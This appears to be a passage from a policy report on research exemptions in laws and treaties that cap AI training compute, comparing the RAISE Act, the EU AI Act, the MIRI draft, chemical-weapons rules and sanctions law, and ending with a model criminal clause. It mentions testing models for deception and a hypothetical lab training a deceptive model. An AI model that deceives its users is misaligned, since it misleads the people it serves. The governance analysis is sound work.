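| Exemption for safety research | Lawful if the purpose is genuine | Lawful if the purpose is genuine | Lawful if the purpose is genuine | What the experiment is for |
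| Permission for each project | Lawful once approved | Lawful once approved | Lawful once approved | A permit |

The table covers only whether the run itself is lawful. Lawmakers could also use a different test to protect a cloud firm that served the laboratory in good faith, even if the run turned out to be unlawful.

### No exemption above the line

The argument against exemptions starts from the reason for having a limit, which is that nobody knows how to build a much more capable system safely. If that is true, the danger of a training run comes from its size and methods, and a professor's good intentions do not change what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate industries whose risks are hundreds of times less likely.

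Few proposals apply this reasoning consistently. Bilge's scheme combines an absolute ban at the top with a single international laboratory below it, which would also do safety research. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues that would let a joint laboratory train models forbidden to everyone else, but would not let it exceed a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Miotti and Wasil propose a similar body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, for models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

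Critics of an exempt consortium object that it would run the same risk as anyone else, because an uncontrollable system is just as dangerous when many governments own it. They also argue that if the limit is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, other countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the consortium cannot be sure either.

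The objection is a strong reply to the claim that a consortium makes dangerous training safe, but who builds the system does affect some of the risk. A laboratory without competitors has less reason to hurry and can stop a run that looks alarming. It can also afford better protection against theft than a university can. An exempt laboratory therefore makes sense if the treaty is mainly meant to prevent a race between companies, but not if the main danger is that nobody can control the result.

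Refusing every exemption would also work against one of the treaty's own aims. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, Scher (2025) said one reason for a halt is to allow time to work out how to develop AI safely. If the ban also stopped the research that could make larger models safe, it would have no obvious end.

### Exemption by status in New York

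A cloud firm can confirm that a customer is a university more easily than it can confirm that a customer's purpose is good. It can look up a university's accreditation in minutes, much as a bank can check a name against the provider list in Resolution 2664. Universities also answer to ethics boards and public funders, and most do not depend on selling models for income.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, exempts universities and safety researchers. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not ban any training outright, but it requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and file a disclosure statement.

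The final version of New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. It separately exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to universities, without requiring that its work be academic. The amendment was adopted on March 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the codified law has the same wording (New York State Senate, *Section 1426*).

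A university's computing center could count as a supplier under a compute-supply offense. New York's Empire AI clause avoided that problem for one shared facility by naming the consortium.

The exemption does not cover a university in another state whose model operates in New York, or any independent safety nonprofit. The words "to the extent" also make the exemption depend on the purpose of the work, so a university's accreditation is not enough to qualify. If a company funded a professor's laboratory to train a model the company wanted, someone would have to decide whether the work was academic research.

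California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as New York's RAISE Act but no exemption for academic institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Neither choice has much downside at that threshold. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the university laboratory's 64 chips would need about 124 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the 10,000 H100s planned for Swiss universities would need more than nine months. Those 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban threshold in the MIRI draft, in less than three days. New York's experience will therefore provide little evidence about exempting universities from a much lower limit, and even less about exempting them from a ban.

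### When the model leaves the university

An exempt university might train a model and then sell it to a company that would not have been exempt. Under an earlier print of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, the company became the "large developer" and took on the Act's duties if the university transferred full intellectual property rights in the model and kept none. A university could have avoided the clause by keeping some minor right, such as permission to continue using the model in teaching.

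The amended Act has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, so a company that only buys a finished model is not one. The company might become one by fine-tuning the model, since the Act counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning together with that of the original run. But the definition also refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a buyer who did only a little fine-tuning could argue that the university had used nearly all of it.

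Two other provisions might apply to the buyer. A large developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but this covers the buyer only if it already counts as a large developer. The state could also try to use a penalty clause that applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without a current disclosure. No court has ruled on this because the Act is not yet in force.

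Transferring a model would matter much more under a training ban. By the time a company acquires a university's model, the training is over, so new duties for the buyer would come too late. A treaty that exempted universities would have to forbid them to transfer the model itself, including through an exclusive license or a spin-off company.

### Exemption by purpose in Europe

A purpose test protects anyone who does the right kind of work, including the independent nonprofit that New York leaves out. Article 2(6) of the European Union's AI Act takes this approach. It excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. The reasons, according to the Act's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, are that the law should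 support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

A separate exclusion covers product research until the developer puts the product on the market or into service. Other AI systems that scientists use in their work remain subject to the Act, according to the official text in the AI Act Explorer. For example, a commercial diagnostic system is still covered when a hospital uses it to collect data for a study.

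Some critics consider the research exclusion too narrow for the way AI researchers work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the law does not account for researchers publishing code and models online alongside their papers. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, agrees and adds that the Act's documentation and compliance duties could apply to many researchers who do not realize it. Suppose the university laboratory trains a model that deceives its users, writes a paper about it and uploads the model so that others can check the results. Its purpose was scientific, but it has made the model available to anyone for any purpose.

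American export rules exempt research intended for publication, whereas publishing a model may remove it from the AI Act's research exemption. A team working in both the US and the EU could therefore have to release its results to qualify for the American exemption and withhold its model to keep the European one.

Others worry that developers will exploit the exclusions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary of a study on medical AI, lists hypothetical ways to do this, including deploying a system offshore, splitting a model across several systems, and adding live data to a supposedly simulated test. Apollo Research argues that Article 2(6) is worded narrowly and does not exempt all of a company's internal use of AI. On that reading, a company that trained a model for research and then used it to write its commercial software would lose the exclusion.

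The phrase "sole purpose" resembles the "exclusively used" test for recommender systems in the November 2026 chip rule, and it would be just as hard for a cloud firm to apply. The firm must decide whether to supply the chips before training starts, but the model's purpose may become clear only afterwards. The European test also belongs to a law about products. Excluding a model that never leaves the laboratory makes sense there because the model cannot harm consumers, but it does not make sense under a ban on the training itself.

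### Separating safety research from better AI

Lawmakers could exempt only safety research, on the argument that a treaty meant to make AI safe should not obstruct the people trying to make it safe. They would have to consider how much of this research needs large training runs, and how much would help someone build the systems the treaty forbids.

Much safety research does not require a large training run. Researchers who examine how an existing model works, or test it for deception, only have to run it. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up about 671 gigabytes. Nine H100s can just hold it, and sixteen can hold it comfortably. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave usually takes a small fraction of the original training compute. A ban on large training runs would not affect most of this work, but a limit on chip-hours might.

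The hard cases are experiments on training, such as testing whether a change made early in training prevents deception later. These require training new models, and results from small ones may not carry over. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers cannot find the most important problems by studying small models. That favors an exemption, but the exemption would have to allow the very models the ban is meant to prevent.

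Safety research overlaps most clearly with capabilities research in work that trains models to give answers people prefer. This training can make a model more likely to follow its instructions, but it can also make the model more capable, because people prefer correct and intelligent answers.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made an early attempt to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capabilities score, using the weighted mixture of results that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capabilities and by their results on tests associated with safety, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation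 of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model's grades for answers to 80 multi-part questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the general tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the study's cutoff for a low correlation is 40%. Models therefore ranked on MT-Bench much as they would have on another general test. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing".

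The study supports a narrower conclusion than the term might suggest. It compares finished models, so it cannot show that any particular safety technique made a model more capable. Larger models would probably do better on both tests without any safety work. Both tests also measure whether people like the answers, where one would expect safety and general ability to overlap most. Ren and colleagues cite earlier methods that made models more robust without necessarily improving their general abilities. The compute figures rely on estimates for 21 of the 26 models, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for 2026 models.

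The most important finding for an exemption is that it is difficult to predict which tests will be separate from capabilities. Ren and colleagues found plausible arguments on both sides of several research areas and concluded that only measurement could settle them. An official therefore could not safely rely on the word "safety" in the title of the laboratory's application. A law could require exempt projects to report general abilities before and after each new technique. But the full results would be available only after training, so they could help officials decide whether to approve the next project, but not the current one.

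### Permission for each project in the MIRI draft

An official who decides case by case can examine the experiment, attach conditions and stop the work if something goes wrong. The older MIRI draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines case-by-case decisions with a power to create wider exemptions.

Under that draft, the treaty agency's fifteen-member executive council could create carve-outs by a two-thirds vote, or ten votes if all members took part. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, with one vote each and no veto. Carve-outs could cover activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the agency's director-general considered the activity safe. A carve-out could permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴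 FLOP.

Without a carve-out, the laboratory's government would have to report the 2 × 10²³ FLOP run to the agency in advance. The run could start if the agency did not reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period any number of times, subject to an appeal against excessive delay. It could also demand copies of the model during and after training. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities, it could pause a whole class of runs, so another university's results could interrupt the laboratory's work.

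The draft's research rules contain no exemption for safety research. They restrict work according to its effect, including any improvement to training methods that makes models more capable or AI development more efficient. They also restrict methods for training across scattered sites and the design of better AI chips. Prompting does not count as a training method because it does not change a model's parameters, and studying an existing model's internal workings usually would not count either. But a new technique that made a model both more obedient and more capable would be restricted.

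A division of the agency would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would have to monitor, and "banned" work. Governments could not assist banned research by funding, teaching or hosting it, or by providing controlled tools or chips. This is close to a ban on supplying compute, but it applies to governments. The penalties they would have to enact are for researchers and organizations that conduct restricted research. The draft does not specify whether a cloud firm that rented chips to those researchers or organizations would face the same penalties.

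Researchers could ask the division what the law allows, and each country would set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This could protect a safety researcher who stumbled on a more efficient training method, although the draft does not promise immunity. Governments could also voluntarily contribute to research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

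Oversight would be intrusive. The agency could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now work in neighboring ones, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in organizations it considered high-risk. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the weak points of the plan. He is somewhat reassured by the small size of the field, which he puts at one or two thousand technical staff at the leading AI companies and perhaps 100,000 people more broadly. A field that small might also allow an agency to review the largest projects individually. Scher warns that watching people would no longer be enough if AI systems did most of the research.

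### Purpose, quantity and place in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 parties, combines several of these tests. Its parties may not assist anyone in activities it prohibits, and they must enact criminal laws to enforce it. A chemical supplier can therefore face a problem much like the cloud firm's, since many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses.

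The Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose, so a company cannot justify keeping a tonne of nerve agent as a research sample.

This consistency requirement would transfer well to compute. Suppose the laboratory says it wants to compare 50 small models, each needing 10²⁰ FLOP, for a total of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If it then asks for 64 H100s for 90 days, it is requesting about forty times the compute it described. A cloud firm could notice the mismatch without judging the science, but it should allow a generous margin because research plans are uncertain.

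The strictest limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agents sarin and VX. Some of these chemicals have legitimate uses. Laboratories use saxitoxin, for example, to test for contaminated shellfish. Part VI of the Convention's Verification Annex allows parties to make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the rules depend on the amount. The last column below is only an illustration of what a treaty on compute might do.

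| Where the work happens | Limit in the Convention | Possible compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 grams a year | Any laboratory, for runs below 10²² FLOP |
| Facility approved by its government, for the same purposes | 10 kilograms a year | Declared data center, for runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One further approved facility for protective work | 10 kilograms a year | One approved site for research on dangerous abilities |
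| A single small-scale facility in each country | No reaction vessel above 100 liters, and 500 liters in total | One national site for larger experiments |
| The whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | A yearly total for all runs above the ordinary limit |

An ordinary laboratory below 100 grams does not have to declare its work to the treaty's organization or accept its routine inspections, although national law may still require a license. One hundred grams of VX contains thousands of potentially lethal doses, but the drafters accepted some risk so that small medical and academic laboratories would not face international inspectors. The rule covers company laboratories on the same terms, so it is not an exemption for universities.

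The lightest tier does not cover protective work, such as making a nerve agent to test gas masks. A party may do this work only at its single small-scale facility or at the one additional approved site. Protective work is probably the closest to weapons development, because it requires real agents and knowledge of how they defeat defenses. The nearest equivalent in AI is research that deliberately creates dangerous behavior. Under this model, researchers doing that work would get access to compute but work at a named place under closer supervision than other scientists.

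Inspectors regularly visit the declared facilities and monitor them with on-site instruments. Governments report on the facilities' work over the past year and declare plans for the next year at least 90 days before it begins. They must also give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical to another country, which must be a party to the convention and may not pass the chemical on. A similar rule against passing on models would address the transfer problem in New York.

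The national ceiling may be the most useful feature for a training treaty. Without one, a government that wants powerful AI might approve every project its universities propose. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP a year for research runs above the ordinary limit, it could approve at most fifty runs the size of the laboratory's, so it would have to choose among the applicants. The ceiling would also limit the damage if officials approved the wrong projects, although a single large run could still use the whole allowance.

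### Where the chemical analogy breaks

A laboratory that makes 50 grams of sarin can use no more than that, but one that trains a model can copy it onto any number of machines. If the model leaks, the limit on training no longer limits its use. A compute treaty would therefore have to regulate the finished model as well as the amount of compute used to train it. For instance, it could require exempt researchers to keep the model at the approved site and delete it when their work ends.

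The lethal dose of sarin also stays the same, so a treaty could keep its 100-gram limit for decades, whereas a FLOP limit would need regular revision.

Chemists knew which substances were dangerous when the Convention's drafters listed them, but an AI developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. Officials approving a training run would estimate the danger from its size and method, even though two runs of the same size could produce models with very different abilities.

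AI chips have many peaceful uses, whereas Schedule 1 chemicals have few. In this respect, chips are more like Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. A plant site generally has to declare production of a Schedule 3 chemical above 30 tonnes a year and becomes open to routine inspection above 200 tonnes, which leaves much of ordinary industry alone. Applying the Schedule 1 rules to every university with a few dozen H100s would be out of proportion to the risk.

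Inspectors can also test samples for traces of a banned chemical, but nobody has an equally reliable way to find out what a chip computed last month. Scher describes methods such as asking the operator to declare its work and rerunning part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match, but he calls this research early-stage.

Governments may also be less willing to accept such limits. Scher notes that most people already see chemical weapons as dangerous but do not yet see AI that way, and that AI's expected benefits are much larger. A country gives up little by accepting a national ceiling on nerve agents, but under a ceiling on AI training it could lose medical research, commercial products and its place in a competition with other states. Its government would therefore have a strong reason to describe as much training as possible as research.

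## How should the exemption be written into the offense?

After lawmakers choose a size limit and decide whom to exempt, they must decide where in the criminal law to put the exemption. Its placement affects who must prove what at trial, which a cautious supplier's lawyer will consider before the supplier accepts an order.

### Definition, defense or license

Suppose the law exempts supply to accredited universities. A cloud firm rents 64 H100s to a university laboratory that is later found to have been working for a barred project. The university had lost its accreditation a week before the firm signed the contract. A letter about this reached the firm's general inbox, but nobody can show whether anyone read it.

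Lawmakers can write the exemption into the definition of the crime, make it a defense, or put it in a license that the crime refers to with words such as "except as authorized". The usual consequences of each option follow, although the details vary between countries.

| | Part of the definition | Defense | License, as in *Ruan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must raise it | The prosecution, in the charge | The accused | The accused, by producing some evidence |
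| Who must prove it | The prosecution must prove that the exemption does not apply | Usually the accused must prove that it does | The prosecution must prove that the accused knowingly acted without authority |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Usually more likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Result if the evidence about the letter is evenly balanced | Acquittal, if the firm had to know about the lapse | Conviction | Acquittal |

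The third column comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruan v. United States* (2022). American drug law makes it a crime to dispense controlled substances "except as authorized". Registered doctors may prescribe them, but a regulation authorizes only prescriptions for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, argued that their prescriptions met this test or that they had not knowingly departed from it. At each trial, the judge told the jury to compare the doctor's conduct with generally accepted medical practice. Both doctors were convicted, and Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison and Kahn to 25.

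The Court held that a doctor must first produce evidence of authority to prescribe (the burden of production). The government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized, or intended it to be (the burden of persuasion). The statute expressly placed the burden of production on the accused, and the Court saw nothing in it that shifted the burden of persuasion away from the government.

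Much of the Court's reasoning would also apply to a cloud firm. Society wants doctors to prescribe, so only the lack of authority makes a prescription wrongful. The regulation is vague, and penalties run to life in prison. The Court said that a strong knowledge requirement then reduces the risk of punishing useful conduct close to the legal limit. Renting out chips is also ordinarily useful, and "legitimate research" would be about as vague as "legitimate medical purpose".

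The government proposed a test of whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to follow professional standards. The Court rejected this because it would make guilt depend on the mental state of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. It was not persuaded that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric beliefs, because prosecutors can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence and juries are less likely to believe an excuse the more unreasonable it is.

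All nine justices agreed to set aside the appeal rulings, but three of them rejected the majority's reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito considered authorization an ordinary defense, which the accused must traditionally prove. He called the majority's version a "new hybrid" and complained that no party had argued about who bears the burden. His criticism is a good reason for a compute statute to spell out the burdens instead of leaving courts to infer them.

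*Ruan* interpreted one drug statute, so it does not settle how courts should treat sanctions licenses. But OFAC's criminal penalties require a willful violation, so a bank that honestly thought a general license covered a payment would have a strong argument at a criminal trial, though it could still face a civil penalty. A compute statute could also require willfulness only for criminal penalties, although a heavy civil fine might frighten suppliers almost as much as a prosecution.

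### Canada's exception and authorization scheme

A treaty that requires states to create a crime should state whether its exemption applies to that crime. The humanitarian exemption in Resolution 2664 left a similar question open. Lewis, Kapoor and Modirzadeh explain in *Resolution 2664 (2022) and Counterterrorism Measures* (2024) that the exemption plainly covers the Security Council's asset freezes. When they wrote, it was unsettled whether the exemption also covers the Council's separate demands that states criminalize support for terrorism. A charity could therefore comply with the freeze and still fear prosecution under national law.

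Canada dealt with the problem in its criminal code in June 2023. The Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan had left Canadian charities and the government at risk of committing terrorist financing by paying ordinary local costs. The code, as amended by the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code and to make consequential amendments* (2023), has two offenses, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. One covers providing property or services for terrorist activity. The other, which is the closer parallel to a compute-supply offense, covers providing them while knowing that a terrorist group will use or benefit from them.

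Neither offense covers a person whose sole purpose is humanitarian assistance under the auspices of an impartial humanitarian organization, if that person makes reasonable efforts to minimize any benefit to terrorist groups. The exemption does not require an application. A parliamentary committee also limited both offenses to people who act "without lawful justification or excuse", a change that the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-41* links to international humanitarian law.

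The amendments do not specify who must prove that the humanitarian exception applies. Public Safety Canada's *2024 Annual Report of the Minister of Public Safety* describes it as something a person may use "as a defence" after a charge, while the 2025 report describes people who meet its conditions as automatically shielded from liability. A bank's lawyer would probably prefer a statute that specified who has the burden of proof.

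Work outside humanitarian assistance, such as running schools or job programs in an area that a terrorist group controls, may need an authorization. One minister first decides whether the work meets a real need and whether the applicant can account for the money. The public safety minister then reviews security and may approve the work if there is no practical way to avoid the risk of benefiting the group and the work's benefits outweigh that risk. An authorization lasts up to five years, and the minister can renew, suspend or revoke it. It protects only against the second offense, so it does not protect a person who intends to finance terrorist activity.

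Two features of the Canadian scheme would be useful for compute. First, an authorization also protects anyone who helps carry out the approved activity, so a charity's bank and trucking company don't need their own. A license for a laboratory could protect its cloud provider in the same way. Second, the minister must answer in writing when an organization asks whether it needs an authorization. Public Safety Canada received one such request in 2024 and two in 2025, and gave one formal response in 2025.

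The scheme opened on June 19, 2024, a year after the law passed, and nobody received a decision that year. By the end of 2025 it had received 15 applications:

- Public Safety Canada had granted eight and renewed one of those authorizations.
- Applicants had withdrawn five.
- Two were still under review.
- Eleven of the 15 were government-sponsored, and only four came from outside applicants.

The approved projects were worth 246.5 million Canadian dollars in total, or about 31 million each. By comparison, 64 H100s for 90 days would cost about 350,000 US dollars at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

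The department refused no applications in 2024 or 2025, but that does not show the scheme is easy to use. Some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, and others may have found that the humanitarian exception covered them. The department admits that missing information for security reviews often caused delays, and it had not yet published target times for decisions. Four outside applications in eighteen months suggest that few small organizations find the process worthwhile, though the exception may already meet most of their needs. The government has no way to track the exception's use, so nobody can check whether it does.

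### The EU's sanctions directive

The European Union writes most of its sanctions directly, but each member state prosecutes violations under its own criminal law. *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* (2024) sets minimum rules for those laws. It requires states to punish certain intentional acts, including making funds available to sanctioned people and trading in forbidden goods, when the act violates a sanctions prohibition. According to its introductory text, conduct under an exemption or an official authorization is not a violation. The exemption is therefore part of the definition of the offense, although each country's own rules govern proof.

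A single sentence in the directive exempts humanitarian assistance and support for basic human needs from its offenses, provided the aid follows the principles of impartiality, humanity, neutrality and independence. Unlike Resolution 2664, the directive does not list eligible organizations, and unlike the Canadian law, it does not require efforts to minimize diversion. A small charity can therefore rely on the exemption as easily as a UN agency can. Without a published list, however, the charity's bank must judge for itself whether the aid is impartial.

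The directive makes breaking the conditions of an authorization a separate crime. Under a similar rule for compute, a laboratory with a 90-day license could commit an offense by deliberately using the chips on the 91st day. Criminal punishment seems reasonable for a licensee who trains a forbidden model, but not for one who files a report late. A compute law could leave late reports and similar lapses to civil fines.

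Member states may also decide that most violations worth less than €10,000 are not crimes, but they must still be able to penalize them in some other way. At $2.50 an hour, and ignoring the exchange rate, €10,000 buys 4,000 hours on an H100. The laboratory's 64 chips would use that up in about two and a half days.

States must ensure that linked acts of the same kind can be added together to reach €10,000, but only if the same offender commits them. This covers a supplier who splits one large sale into ten small ones, but not ten suppliers who each sell €9,000 of computing time to one barred project without knowing about each other. An aggregation rule for compute has to add up what each customer receives as well as what each supplier sells.

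National laws have been slow to follow. *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive* (Wahl, 2025) reports that states had until May 20, 2025 to comply, and that the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 of them on July 24. *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that the Commission had closed six of those cases by June 18, 2026, though O'Kane names only five countries. He counts nine others as ongoing, including four against countries that had since passed laws.

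The European Commission gave Spain, France and Austria a final warning on June 4, 2026, with two months to reply before it could take them to court (Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para que castigue penalmente la elusión* (2026)). Austria's justice ministry had a draft law ready in 2025, but the governing coalition could not agree on it, according to Vindobona's *EU Commission Steps Up Legal Pressure on Vienna*.

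An international compute treaty would probably face longer delays, because most treaty bodies, unlike the EU, cannot take slow members to court. Under the €10,000 option, the same sale can also be a crime in one member state but not in its neighbor. A cloud firm with customers in both would tend to follow the stricter law everywhere. A treaty meant to protect small users would therefore have to make its exemption mandatory in every country.

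### A model clause (the author's illustration)

No one has enacted or proposed the clause below. It assumes that a treaty bans unlicensed training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and that the law counts every H100-hour as 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A "barred project" is such a run, or an organization that the treaty body has listed for conducting one. "The authority" is the national regulator.

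1. A person commits an offense by supplying computing power to a barred project while knowing that it is one, or while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it is one.
2. Paragraph 1 does not apply if the customer uses no more than 150,000 H100-hours in any twelve months. A chip that the customer has bought counts as 8,760 hours in every year after the sale.
3. For paragraph 2, a supplier must add together accounts that its own records, or a notice from the authority, show to have the same owner or payer, or to be working on the same training run.
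4. Anyone may supply an institution on the authority's published list with up to 600,000 H100-hours per project in any twelve months, for the institution's own research.
5. Paragraphs 2 and 4 do not protect a supplier who knows that the work is for a barred project.
6. The authority may license a named safety project to use more computing power, on stated conditions, and must decide within 90 days. A run above the treaty's limit also needs the treaty body's consent. The license protects everyone who helps to carry out the project under its terms.
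7. A supplier has not ignored a serious risk if it confirmed who the customer was, who was paying and what work the customer planned, and resolved every warning sign that its records showed. A supplier who relied on the authority's published guidance or written answer commits no offense, even if the authority later changes its view.
8. If a defendant produces evidence that paragraph 2, 4, 6 or 7 applies, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it does not, and that the defendant knew this or consciously ignored a serious risk of it.
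9. Every month, suppliers must report each customer that used more than 5,000 H100-hours. Failure to report leads to a civil fine.
10. The license in paragraph 4 ends after four years unless the authority renews it, and the authority must announce its decision a year ahead. The authority may lower the limits in paragraphs 2 and 4 on six months' notice. Orders already accepted may continue for 90 days after either change.
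11. Supply outside paragraphs 2 to 7 is not an offense for that reason alone.

Paragraph 1 includes conscious risk-taking because paragraph 7 would otherwise be largely redundant. If only actual knowledge were criminal, a supplier who checked honestly and found nothing would be innocent even without paragraph 7. The wider offense lets prosecutors charge suppliers who prefer not to know, and paragraph 7 sets out how everyone else can avoid liability.

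Paragraph 11 addresses the worry that lawyers will infer from a license for universities that supplying anyone else is illegal. A start-up above the size limit loses automatic protection, but its supplier commits no crime unless the start-up is a barred project.

### Five cases

| Case | H100-hours | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The university laboratory rents 64 chips for 90 days | 138,240 | Protected by paragraph 2, or by paragraph 4 if the university is listed |
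| A start-up holds five accounts at one cloud firm and pays with one company card | 200,000 | No automatic protection, but lawful if the firm makes its checks |
| A listed university secretly uses 500 chips for 45 days on behalf of a barred company | 540,000 | Protected, unless the firm knew |
| An independent safety group wants 2,000 chips for 90 days | 4,320,000 | Needs a specific license if any run will exceed the ban |
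| A firm rents 700 chips for 60 days to a supposed hospital despite warning signs | 1,008,000 | Guilty, if the customer was a barred project and the firm consciously ignored the risk |

The university laboratory gets its chips, and the firm does not have to settle every doubt about funding and logins. But paragraph 3 adds up accounts with the same owner, and a university owns all its laboratories, so this order leaves the rest of the university only 11,760 hours at that firm, little more than one chip running all year. A second laboratory would push the total over the limit. A listed university can move to paragraph 4, which would let this project run its 64 chips all year, but an unlisted small college cannot.

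The start-up's five accounts might be innocent. About 23 chips running all year would use 200,000 chip-hours, and a company could need that many just to answer its customers' questions with an existing model. The cloud firm has to ask who is paying and what the chips are for, and may then serve the start-up without a license. But nothing in the clause stops the firm from refusing the start-up if it finds these checks too expensive.

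A dishonest start-up could open accounts at twelve cloud firms and run slightly fewer than seven chips at each for a year. Together the accounts could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without any of them reaching the monthly reporting threshold. Paragraph 3 would not help, because no firm's records would show the link between accounts, and the authority would have no reports to compare. The only obstacle would be the difficulty of training one model across distant sites.

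In the university's case, the clause protects the cloud firm, while anyone at the university who knowingly passes the computing power on is punishable as a supplier under paragraph 1. But by the time an investigator finds out, the barred company has had 540,000 H100-hours, or nearly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three-quarters of a banned run. It could get the rest from a second university. The authority could then take the first university off its list, but that would hurt hundreds of unrelated researchers unless the authority could exclude a single project, as OFAC's director can exclude one user of a license.

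Whether the safety group needs a license depends on its research. Its 2,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. If it only wants to test existing models, its project is not barred and needs no license. But few cloud firms would take its word for that on an order worth almost $11 million, so the group will probably have to apply in either case. Unlike a student or a small laboratory, a group with that budget can afford an application. The 90-day limit may be optimistic, since Canada's scheme decided nothing in its first six months. The clause does not automatically approve applications left undecided after 90 days, because a run several times the banned size should not go ahead merely because an office is understaffed. A delay could therefore make the group lose a research season through no fault of its own.

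In the fifth case, suppose the "hospital" paid from an account belonging to a company on the treaty body's list, and a manager told staff not to ask about it. Those facts would be strong evidence that the firm consciously ignored a risk, and paragraph 7 would not protect the firm because it left a warning sign unresolved. Under *Ruan*'s approach, the prosecution would still have to prove what the firm's own people understood, not what a careful firm would have noticed. A firm so disorganized that nobody looked at the payment might therefore escape conviction.

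The EU is stricter with careless suppliers. Its directive requires member states to punish serious negligence, as well as intent, in forbidden trade in military and dual-use goods. Adding negligence to the compute offense would catch disorganized firms, but honest suppliers would then have to worry about how a jury might judge their checks years later. A civil fine for failing to make basic checks on large orders would be a reasonable compromise.

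The clause deliberately treats small orders more leniently, because otherwise the cost of checking would lead many firms to refuse small customers. If the false hospital had rented 50 chips for 90 days, or 108,000 hours, paragraph 2 would have protected the firm even though it ignored the payment, as long as it did not actually know.

### Objections that the clause is too lax

People who think a banned model could end human life would object to several of these results. The allowances would also become less safe as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a project of 600,000 H100-hours could match today's banned run after about two months, so the six months' notice in paragraph 10 is too slow. Starting at 300,000 hours would delay the problem to about nine months, but the laboratory could then run its 64 chips for only about half a year.

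Fine-tuning is a second weakness, because the small-scale allowance of 150,000 hours is more than twice the MIRI draft's limit for fine-tuning. If the treaty had such a limit, paragraph 2 would protect suppliers whose customers were breaking it. Drafters would have to reduce everyone's allowance to about 69,000 hours or accept the gap.

Prosecutors might also object that paragraph 8 makes them disprove claims about facts that only the supplier knows. The evidence requirement partly answers this objection, because a firm would first have to show its records of the checks to use paragraph 7. A firm could still fill its files with forms that nobody read. The authority could reduce that risk by inspecting a sample of files, as bank examiners do.

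### Objections that the clause is too burdensome

The size limit would catch some customers who don't train models. A hospital that runs 20 chips all year to read scans uses about 175,000 chip-hours, so its supplier must check it as if it might be a secret developer. Paragraph 11 keeps serving the hospital lawful, but the evidence from banks suggests that some suppliers will notice only that they have lost protection.

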